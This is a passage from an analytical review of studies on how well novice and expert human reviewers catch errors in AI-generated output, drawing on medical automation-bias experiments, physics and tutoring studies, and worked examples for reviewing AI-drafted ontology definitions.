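Suppose two novices would each approve 80 out of 100 wrong definitions. The first is unsure about 60 of the 80 and passes them to a specialist who catches 80% of errors. The specialist catches 48, and the other 32 are published. The second novice is unsure about only 8, so the specialist catches about 6, and about 74 are published. The two novices know equally little, but referring definitions they doubt to a specialist catches very few of the second novice's errors. The first novice takes up more of the specialist's time, since they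 will also doubt some correct definitions.

In the DRAGON-AI study, evaluators who said they were unsure rated AI and human definitions almost the same. They are easier to protect than evaluators who lack knowledge but feel confident. Any confident but ignorant evaluators would have been counted with the experts, narrowing the gap between AI and human ratings in that group. The gap was widest among confident evaluators, so the ignorant ones were probably a minority of the confident curators, but confidence ratings alone can't identify them.

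## Novices and experts compared on wrong AI output

Researchers can test whether expertise helps reviewers catch wrong output by showing the same output to people with different levels of expertise and counting how many reject it. Medical researchers have done most of this work, usually in studies of automation bias, where participants see an automated suggestion alongside the evidence before making a decision. A few other studies asked participants to judge a finished text, as ontology reviewers do.

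### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category presented as an AI system's suggestion, but the researchers had made up the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

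| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Minimum d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced ones, but they still got fewer than half right.

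The last column is calculated from the other two. Radiologists must have rejected the suggestion if they gave a correct rating after a wrong suggestion or an incorrect rating after a right one. By this count, the inexperienced radiologists rejected 19.8% of the wrong suggestions and 20.3% of the right ones, so they weren't telling them apart. The very experienced radiologists rejected more of the wrong suggestions and slightly fewer of the right ones, so greater suspicion alone doesn't explain the difference. The d′ values are minimums because some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then picked another wrong category.

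The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to ordinary practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that 12 errors in 40 is far more than clinical systems make, and that the readings had no consequences. Sánchez also describes an experiment that showed physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy suffered about equally, so labeling something as written by a person may not make people more careful with it. This matters for the DRAGON-AI study, whose evaluators didn't know which definitions were the AI's.

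Dratsch and colleagues gave the radiologists a suggestion with every mammogram, including the 12 where it was wrong, so they didn't measure how well each group would have read those 12 without one. If those mammograms were hard to read, some of the difference between groups may come from ordinary skill at reading mammograms.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include readings without AI. Nine readers, three at each level of experience, examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without, for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless, such as an artery that is naturally funnel-shaped where it branches off. The table shows how often readers rated these ten scans as unremarkable:

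| Experience | Without AI | With the false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without AI, the inexperienced readers dismissed these scans as often as the very experienced ones did. The inexperienced readers may have judged the scans correctly, then changed their minds because of the AI's mark, which would be a failure to trust their own knowledge. Or they may never have noticed the odd-looking artery. A very experienced reader knows why a funnel-shaped branch is harmless, but an inexperienced reader may not know this when the AI marks one. The two groups would then have scored the same without AI for different reasons, and the difference in knowledge would have shown only when the AI made a false mark.

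Each group had three readers, so one unusually stubborn or trusting person could change the result. But the direction of the result agrees with the mammography study and with a review by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often.

### Knowledge tested question by question

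Years of experience are a crude measure of whether someone knows a particular fact. A dermatologist with 20 years in practice may never have treated a certain rare disease. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured knowledge more precisely in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by asking people each question before showing them the AI's answer.

They recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

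1. The physician answered alone.
2. The physician saw the answer of an AI system built on Llama 4 Scout, with passages from guidelines and a textbook that it cited, and judged whether each passage supported the answer.
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases, or 12.5%, which is a more realistic error rate than in the mammography study. The paper's counts show what happened in those 92 cases:

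| Physician's first answer | Cases where the AI was wrong | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48 | 31 (65%) |
| Incorrect | 44 | 0 |

Physicians who had the right answer before seeing the AI's answer kept it about two thirds of the time, and those who didn't have it never found it. Their zero success rate overstates how often they accepted the AI's answer, because a physician could reject it and keep a different wrong one. Some of the 17 correct answers that physicians abandoned may have been lucky guesses, which people give up easily.

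Whether the physicians thought the citations supported the AI mattered even more. Among the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 when they judged no passage supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged at least one did. Chanda and colleagues note that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. An editor checking an AI-drafted definition could likewise mistake a relevant reference for a supporting one. However, the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and the physicians judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have read the passages more generously.

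### Physicians trained to use AI

Some people argue that reviewers need knowledge of AI more than knowledge of the subject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

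Three physicians who didn't know which group was which scored the participating physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If these averages cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three without errors, the loss on the flawed three was about 28 points. *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors.

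The trial shows that physicians with AI training can still be misled, but it doesn't compare novices with experts. As Sánchez notes, every participant had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show that the course was useless; untrained physicians might have done worse.

### Radiologists reading explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to both an LLM's conclusion and its prose. The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step explanation. The researchers used GPT-4's own mistakes rather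 than planting any.

| Format | Wrong diagnoses, out of 20 | Radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 5 | 25–31% |
| List of five | 7 (first on the list) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 4 | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw the ranked list repeated its errors most often. Those who saw step-by-step explanations were the most accurate overall, 12.2 percentage points above the control group. The comparison of errors isn't quite fair, because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in different formats. A radiologist could also have made the same mistake without seeing the AI's output.

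Spitzer and colleagues compared the accuracy of radiologists with less than 12 years' experience and those with more, and also looked at specialists on cases from their own field. Step-by-step explanations helped all these groups about equally. However, the researchers didn't report how often each group followed a wrong diagnosis, so the study doesn't show whether experience makes radiologists better at rejecting errors.

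When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its step-by-step explanation was wrong, 94% of the radiologists' answers agreed with the diagnosis, compared with 91% when both were right. The radiologists' job was to name the disease, so a wrong explanation gave them no reason to disagree. An ontology reviewer, however, has to catch false details like the ones in those explanations.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians often failed to improve their answers, or made them worse, after seeing a biased LLM response. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce this effect. The study's estimates are extremely uncertain.

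### Physics students judging finished answers

The study most like ontology review is about introductory mechanics. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein analysed how 97 physics students at the University of Göttingen rated four answers to each of three questions. The students were told that ChatGPT had written every answer, but the researchers had written one correct answer to each question. The other nine came from a version of ChatGPT released in January 2023, long since superseded, and all of them were wrong, incomplete or misleading.

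One question was whether a solid or a hollow cylinder of the same mass and radius rolls down a slope faster. The solid one does, because its mass is closer to the centre, so it takes less energy to spin. One of ChatGPT's answers had the solid cylinder as faster but gave the false reason that it was harder to spin. A student who remembered only the result might have accepted that explanation.

Before reading the answers, students estimated how many points out of six they would get for the question in an exam. They then rated each answer's correctness, completeness and suitability as a model solution, and the researchers combined these ratings into an accuracy score. Students rated the language separately. Because they made their estimates first, spotting an obvious mistake in an answer couldn't raise those estimates, as it may have raised confidence in the DRAGON-AI study.

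On the cylinder question, the correct answer averaged 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy, while ChatGPT's answers averaged about 2.1. The averages for language were much closer, at 4.1 and about 3.6. Students who expected a higher exam mark saw a larger difference in accuracy between the correct answer and ChatGPT's. This was also true, though less clearly, for a question about waves. Physics faculty, who had rated the answers in a pilot, saw a larger difference than the students did.

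Toro and colleagues found the same pattern in the DRAGON-AI study, but here the researchers knew which answers were wrong. A smaller gap therefore means that students were worse at telling right from wrong, whereas in the DRAGON-AI study it could partly reflect taste. In both studies, though, the gap could have narrowed from either side.

Self-rated knowledge explained 14% of the variation in the gap on the cylinder question and 11% on the wave question. For individual students, these figures correspond to correlations of at most 0.37 and 0.33, far below the 0.973 in the DRAGON-AI study. This difference is expected if the 0.973 describes averages rather than individuals.

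The relationship disappeared on the hardest question, which was new to most of the students. The question was why scraps of paper in a glass of water gather in the middle of the bottom when someone stirs the water. This happens because friction slows the water at the bottom, which sets up a current towards the centre. In one of ChatGPT's answers, the explanation was a "buoyancy effect" and a natural balancing of the currents that brings the scraps to rest in the middle. Students rated this answer's language as highly as the correct answer's. They rated its accuracy significantly lower than the correct answer's, but the gap was smaller than for any other ChatGPT answer.

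Dahlkemper and colleagues suggest that this answer did well because it contained no plainly wrong statement and seemed to answer the question. It left out the explanation itself, and novices have trouble noticing omissions. With so few knowledgeable students, the study may also have had little chance of detecting a benefit from knowledge.

### Laypeople judging medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, also asked people to judge finished texts. They took patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. In one example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 said it might. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. A layperson could not tell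 from GPT-3's cautious reply that it had missed the cause.

Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers used their ratings to select 30 "high accuracy" and 30 "low accuracy" ones. They mixed these with 30 doctors' answers. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each judged ten answers without knowing who had written them:

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness, out of 5 |
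|---|---|---|
| High-accuracy AI | 95% | 4.26 |
| Low-accuracy AI | 87% | 4.06 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 |

Shekar and colleagues emphasise that people trusted low-accuracy AI answers about as much as doctors' answers. Comparing low-accuracy with high-accuracy AI answers is a better test of error detection, because some of the doctors' replies were rambling and full of typing errors. Participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. They could tell the two kinds apart slightly, but rarely rejected either.

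The physicians' ratings defined which answers were bad, so the apparent sharp contrast between physicians, who recognised the bad answers, and laypeople, who didn't, can't show how many errors physicians miss. The standard was also loose. An answer counted as low-accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and one said "yes" when asked whether it was accurate, even though nobody had called it wrong.

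The physicians who set the labels also knew they were rating an AI. Three of them later rated the doctors' answers too, and scored the AI's answers much lower for accuracy. Six other physicians, who didn't know the sources, found no significant difference between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Some of the apparent gap between experts and the public may therefore come from the experts' attitude to AI rather than their medical knowledge.

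### The warning about novice programmers

Toro and colleagues support their concern about novice editors by citing *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer* (2022), an early study of an AI tool that suggests code. It concludes that Copilot can be an asset to experts but a liability to people who don't know the problem or how to write correct code. That conclusion is plausible, but the study compared Copilot's solutions with human solutions and didn't measure how well programmers with different levels of experience catch Copilot's mistakes. It recommends a study of varied participants as future work.

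Kabir and colleagues had 12 programmers judge ChatGPT's answers. This was a small test of the idea, and familiarity with the topic made no significant difference. The claim about novice programmers is therefore much less well supported than the claim about inexperienced radiologists.

### Which studies resemble reviewing a definition

An ontology reviewer gets a finished text and has to decide whether it is true. Few of these studies combine that task with known errors and a fair comparison of expertise:

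| Study | What people judged | Share wrong | Measure of expertise | Compared on wrong output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Image, with a suggested category | 12 of 40 | Experience | Yes |
| Aneurysm study | Scan, with AI marks | 10 of 20 | Experience | Yes |
| Chanda and colleagues | Medical question, with a suggested answer | 12.5% | Answer given before seeing the AI's | Yes |
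| Trial of AI-trained physicians | Written case, with optional advice | 3 of 6 | None | No |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Scan, with a suggested diagnosis | 4 to 7 of 20 | Years and specialty | No, overall accuracy only |
| Dahlkemper and colleagues | Finished answer | 9 of 12 | Expected exam mark | Yes |
| Shekar and colleagues | Finished answer | 30 of 90 low-accuracy | Public or physician | No, physicians set the labels |

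The studies of advice differ from ontology review in ways that could push the results in either direction. A radiologist can check a suggestion against the mammogram, but a curator has only the definition unless they open the references. But the radiologist must find the right category to count as correct, whereas a curator who knows that the mitral cell's axon leaves the olfactory bulb can reject a definition that places it entirely inside, without knowing exactly where it goes. The 19.8% and 45.5% from the mammography study are therefore poor estimates of how many wrong definitions new and experienced curators would catch.

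The physics study used the right task, but it measured knowledge indirectly, by expected exam mark. Its errors were also mostly in the central explanation, so they were probably easier to notice than a single wrong term, such as "pterygoid" in place of "sphenoid". Cantor and Marsh's experiment is closer in both respects because it compared biology and history students by their training and changed single facts, but it used questions instead of AI-written text.

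## When experts miss errors or reject correct output

Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Some of them may have lacked the knowledge to read those images correctly. But experts also miss errors when they have everything they need to catch them, and they sometimes reject correct AI output.

### Grades with the answers already marked

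In a grading experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, reviewers needed almost no subject knowledge. The researchers recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece, with about 20 years' experience on average. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and others that an AI grading system had. The grade was always wrong:

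- **Too harsh:** four answers were correct, so the work deserved 8.
- **Too lenient:** one answer was correct, so the work deserved 2.

The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved. The "grading fairness gap" is how far that grade was from the fair one, in either direction. A teacher who kept the 5 would have a gap of 3, and one who gave the fair grade would have a gap of 0.

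| Proposed grade | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

With harsh grades, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. With lenient grades, the label had no statistically significant effect, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect larger than the one for harsh grades.

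Every teacher could see the marked answers, so ignorance can't explain why they kept the same harsh grade more often when it was labeled as an AI's. But the label accounts for only a small part of the gap between the teachers' grades and the fair grade. Teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the harsh grade still ended up 1.38 points from the fair one on average. Some may have stayed close to the proposed 5 because they saw it first, and others may not have thought each answer was worth exactly two points. A group that saw no proposed grade would have helped separate these explanations.

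Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is mixed. A statistical analysis attributed 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades to teachers' ratings of the grader's ability. However, teachers rated the colleague's ability higher than the AI's even when the grade was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more able. They also rated the grader after entering their own grade, so they may have chosen ratings to fit it.

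The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were confident with technology, those under 51 and those with postgraduate degrees, but no clear effect on their counterparts. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain. Years of teaching made no significant difference.

The DRAGON-AI evaluators saw no such label, but a Cell Ontology editor who has just asked an AI for a draft knows that an AI wrote it. The effect of knowing this is hard to predict, because a definition isn't harsh or lenient, and the label made little difference to the physicians in the experiment Sánchez describes.

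Physicians have also accepted an AI's errors when they had the evidence to detect them. DHInsights describes experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI system wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. The physicians saw each patient's outcome, which was enough to work out that the two groups responded alike, but they didn't notice the misclassification. In the second experiment, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment, and the physicians missed that too. The physicians' results were close to those of laypeople in an earlier study by the same team.

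### Physicians with a queue of drafts

Reviewing AI drafts is often routine work that experts do quickly. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
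- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Some may not have known the latest vaccine guidance. But primary care physicians learn the signs of ketoacidosis, and 15 of the 20 missed that error.

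Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any changes. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. Edits to an AI-drafted definition are therefore weak evidence that somebody has checked its facts, because the editor may only have shortened it.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians grew less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. But the physicians' workload and the share of faulty drafts didn't vary, so the experiment can't show whether either caused the misses. It also doesn't show how many of these mistakes the physicians would have made writing the replies themselves.

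Clinicians seem less willing to accept AI drafts in real use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that few clinicians used AI-drafted replies in live pilots and nearly all drafts needed editing. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts. Busy physicians can ignore a draft, but Biro's participants had to deal with every one.

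Clinicians also vary greatly in how much they edit AI output. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a study of AI-written notes of clinic visits, some physicians changed about 2% of the words on average, while others changed up to 69%. Physicians left about 15% of the notes unedited, though some of those may have needed no changes.

Expert review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician can check such a note against their own memory of what was said, but an ontology editor can't do this for a cell they have never studied. Careful checking also takes time. Physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost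 Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), so a reviewer who was promised a time-saving tool has a reason to skim.

### Experience and the benefit of AI help

An organisation might hope to solve the problem by giving AI tools only to its most experienced staff. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for traits that predict which radiologists benefit from AI. They compared how 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probabilities for 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs.

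AI assistance reduced some radiologists' average error by up to 1.4 points on a 100-point scale and increased others' by up to 1.3. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest radiology, previous use of AI tools nor accuracy without AI predicted who would benefit.

That last result depends on measuring skill and benefit on separate sets of cases. A radiologist who does badly on a set of cases partly through bad luck will probably do better on a second reading, with or without AI. If researchers use the same unassisted readings to measure both skill and improvement, weak radiologists will therefore seem to benefit most. Yu and colleagues found this false pattern in their own data, and it was no longer significant once they used separate sets.

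The size of the AI's error mattered much more than the radiologist's background. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points, though only 371 readings involved an AI error that large.

These results are compatible with the mammography study, where experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, because Yu and colleagues measured the net benefit over right and wrong predictions. A novice who gains a lot from the right ones and loses a lot from the wrong ones can have the same net benefit as an expert who ignores both. The radiologists who were more accurate without AI were still generally more accurate with it.

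### Tutors who overrode correct judgements

Experts who distrust an AI can do worse than novices who follow it. In *AI Knows Best?* by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited through the website Prolific judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. All of them first studied guidelines under which effective praise mentions something specific the student did, preferably their effort, so "good job" isn't effective. They then judged 20 responses without AI and 80 with GPT-4's answer shown, sometimes along with an explanation or highlighting. The researchers chose the responses so that GPT-4 was right 80% of the time.

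| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Rejected GPT-4's verdict when it was wrong | 30% | 20% |
| Rejected GPT-4's verdict when it was right | 18% | 11% |

The last three rows are calculated from the averages that Chen and colleagues report for each format. The tutors caught more of GPT-4's errors, but they also overrode more of its correct verdicts. There were four times as many correct verdicts as errors, so the tutors lost more accuracy by overriding correct verdicts than they gained by catching errors. Anyone who had agreed with GPT-4 every time would have scored 80%.

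The tutors and non-tutors both had a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4, so the tutors were no better at telling GPT-4's wrong verdicts from its right ones. They were more willing to object, with a criterion (c) of about 0.7 compared with 1.0 for the non-tutors. If a study had counted only the errors caught, the tutors would have looked like the better reviewers.

However, the tutors weren't experts in a strong sense. Their average age was 22, and without AI they did no better than the non-tutors. The correct answers were also judgements, made by two senior tutors who labelled the responses and a learning scientist who settled their disagreements, so some of the "mistaken" overrides may have been reasonable opinions.

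The pattern may depend as much on whether people consider themselves experts as on what they know. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports earlier findings that experts discount even superior advice while novices follow even poor advice, but its own experiment defines experts as people who see themselves that way. If seeing themselves as experts is enough to make people discount advice, a curator's confidence could lead to harsh ratings even where the curator lacks knowledge.

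### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Highly trained professionals also make poor use of good predictions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that supplied Yu's data, and analysed 227 radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them. It gave a patient with a condition a higher probability of having it than a patient without it about 85% of the time. Ideally combining the AI's prediction with the radiologist's own judgement would have raised this to 88%. But showing radiologists the AI's predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average.

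The radiologists didn't ignore the AI. Their estimates moved towards its predictions, but not in the way that would have made the best use of them. Agarwal and colleagues describe this with a formula:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is if the patient has the condition than if they don't. Someone who combined the two sources correctly would have b = d = 1. The researchers found that b was smaller than d, a pattern they call automation neglect.

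Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's prediction is six times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. The odds should become 6 to 4, or 60%. If b is only 0.5, the radiologist multiplies the odds by √6, or about 2.4, instead of 6, and reaches an estimate of 38%. They would probably decide that the patient is healthy, although the evidence as a whole favors the condition.

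The radiologists also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, even though its prediction came from the same X-ray. If an ambiguous shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, an AI prediction based on the same shadow adds little, and counting it in full can lead to a worse decision. AI assistance helped when the AI gave a condition a very low probability but hurt when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid both mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

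Overconfidence is a likely cause of the first mistake. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, so the same reviewer can give one AI answer too little weight and check another too little.

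### When the reference answer is wrong

To judge whether an expert wrongly rejected an AI's answer, researchers need a reliable answer to compare it with, and that usually comes from other experts. In the radiology experiment, the reference answer was the average opinion of five chest specialists. If the specialists were wrong about a patient, a radiologist or an AI that was right would get a worse score.

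When Toro and colleagues tested DRAGON-AI on links between terms, they first counted a proposed link as right only if the existing ontology contained it. By this standard, 67.5% of gpt-4's links in the anatomy ontology Uberon were right. Then they checked the mismatches by hand, and the figure rose to 74.3%. About one in five of the links that had counted as errors were acceptable, and the evaluator opened five requests on Uberon's issue tracker as a result. In the Human Phenotype Ontology, the same check found only about one in fifty such mismatches acceptable.

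Some of the links the check accepted as correct were alternative ways to classify a structure, so the ontology wasn't necessarily wrong to lack them. The check could only raise gpt-4's score, because nobody re-examined the links on which gpt-4 and the ontology agreed. If both made the same mistake, it still counted as correct.

A recent physics test with much harder questions had the same issue. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, who also supplied the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. One is to find the "Page time" of a particular black hole model, which requires adapting equations from a paper on a five-dimensional version and solving them numerically.

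OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web. Its score looked lower at first because several more of its answers didn't match the specialists'. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right each time. The subtitle of *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), "Expert Re-Grading Reveals Broken Evaluations", indicates that other physics tests have similar problems.

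The specialists could settle these disagreements because each problem had a definite numerical answer and they were willing to redo the calculation. A curator who disagrees with an AI about a cell type may have only a few papers to consult, and those may contradict each other.

### Why mistaken rejection matters more as models improve

When an AI makes fewer errors, a reviewer has fewer chances to be right in objecting and more chances to be wrong. The table shows what would happen if reviewers kept objecting at the tutors' rates, to 30% of wrong outputs and 18% of correct ones, while the AI improved:

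| AI's error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 122 | 109 |
| 20% | 61 | 145 |
| 5% | 15 | 172 |
| 1% | 3 | 179 |

At these rates, the reviewers' objections would be wrong more often than right once the AI's error rate fell below about 37%. For a better reviewer, who catches 80% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs, that threshold would be about 6%.

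Like the students sorting blood cells, real reviewers would probably object less often as errors became rarer. They would make fewer mistaken rejections but miss a larger share of the remaining errors, which might also be subtler.

The harm from a mistaken rejection depends on what the editor does next. If the editor rechecks the references, the mistake wastes a few minutes. If the editor replaces a correct definition with a wrong one, the review has added an error to the ontology. Users can report a false definition after it is published, but mistaken rejections are hard to discover because users never see the correct draft that the editor deleted.

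Specialist knowledge can lead reviewers to reject correct output. A neuroscientist who uses "interneuron" in its narrower sense might delete the link to that term from the mitral cell's entry, although the link is correct in the Cell Ontology's broad sense. A novice would keep the link because they don't know the narrower sense.

Mistaken rejection could also explain part of the gaslighting effect. Confident evaluators may have given low scores to some accurate definitions that differed from what they had learned. If so, the gap in scores between confident and unsure evaluators overstates how many more errors the confident ones caught.

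## Ways of reviewing AI drafts that catch more errors

A reviewer may miss an error because they don't know which bone the foramen rotundum is in, or because they know but read too fast. Each measure an ontology team could take helps with some of these failures and does little about others.

### Sending definitions to people who know the subject

The simplest measure is to match reviewers to subjects, so that somebody knows the fact that contradicts the draft. The best support is Cantor and Marsh's experiment, in which biology and history students each caught more distortions in their own field. The Cell Ontology already does some of this. Tan and colleagues describe how its curators worked with the immunologist Lewis Lanier to revise its entries for innate lymphoid cells, a family of immune cells.

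Many specialists lack the technical skill to edit an ontology, so the Cell Ontology's editors have made it easier for them to contribute when they spot an error. A biologist can write a near-English instruction on the issue tracker, such as "rename" followed by a term's identifier and its new name, and software turns it into a proposed edit. Another tool posts a readable summary of how a proposed change would affect the rest of the ontology.

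No team has a specialist for every term, so reviewers also need a way to mark a definition as outside their subject. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from Nature journals. One scientist marked three of an AI's criticisms as correct but commented each time, "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure". The criticisms may well have been right, but counting those marks as expert approval would mean counting guesses. A "not my subject" button, alongside approve and reject, would have kept these marks separate from expert judgments.

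Such a button depends on reviewers knowing that they are unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) instead used the AI's uncertainty to choose which sentences people reviewed. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web and judges whether a sentence is accurate. It judged each of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed. Sentences with a confidence of 62% or lower went to people recruited online.

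| Who judged | Sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI | All 1,918 | 87.7% |
| People, by majority vote | All 1,918 | 80.6% |
| AI | The 280 it was least sure of | 60.5% |
| People, by majority vote | The same 280 | 71.3% |
| **AI, with people judging those 280** | **All 1,918** | **89.3%** |

The people were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the result because they judged only the sentences where the AI did badly. An ontology team could use the same method to choose which drafts to send to its few specialists.

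The method fails when the AI is confidently wrong. For example, an LLM that has learned the wrong bone may give the same wrong answer 50 times. Based on the table, the AI was about 92% accurate on the other 1,638 sentences, which leaves roughly 125 wrong verdicts that no person checked.

### When a second reviewer adds little

Having two people review every definition can catch more errors than having one. Suppose each catches 44% of errors, like the EduPanel raters, and an objection from either one stops a definition. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.56², or 31%, of the errors, so together they will catch 69%.

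Their misses usually are related, because an error that takes neuroscience to spot will get past everybody who hasn't studied it. If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of the errors, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ρ = 0 this gives the 31% above. With ρ = 1 it gives 56%, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

In an invented example, 50 of 100 wrong definitions have flaws that any careful reader could notice, such as a missing "raw", and the other 50 have flaws that take subject knowledge to catch. Generalists catch 80% of the first group but only 8% of the second, or 44% overall. A specialist catches 80% of the first group and 60% of the second.

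| Reviewers | Visible flaws caught, of 50 | Flaws needing knowledge caught, of 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Two generalists | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| One specialist | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| A generalist and a specialist | 48 | 32 | 80 |

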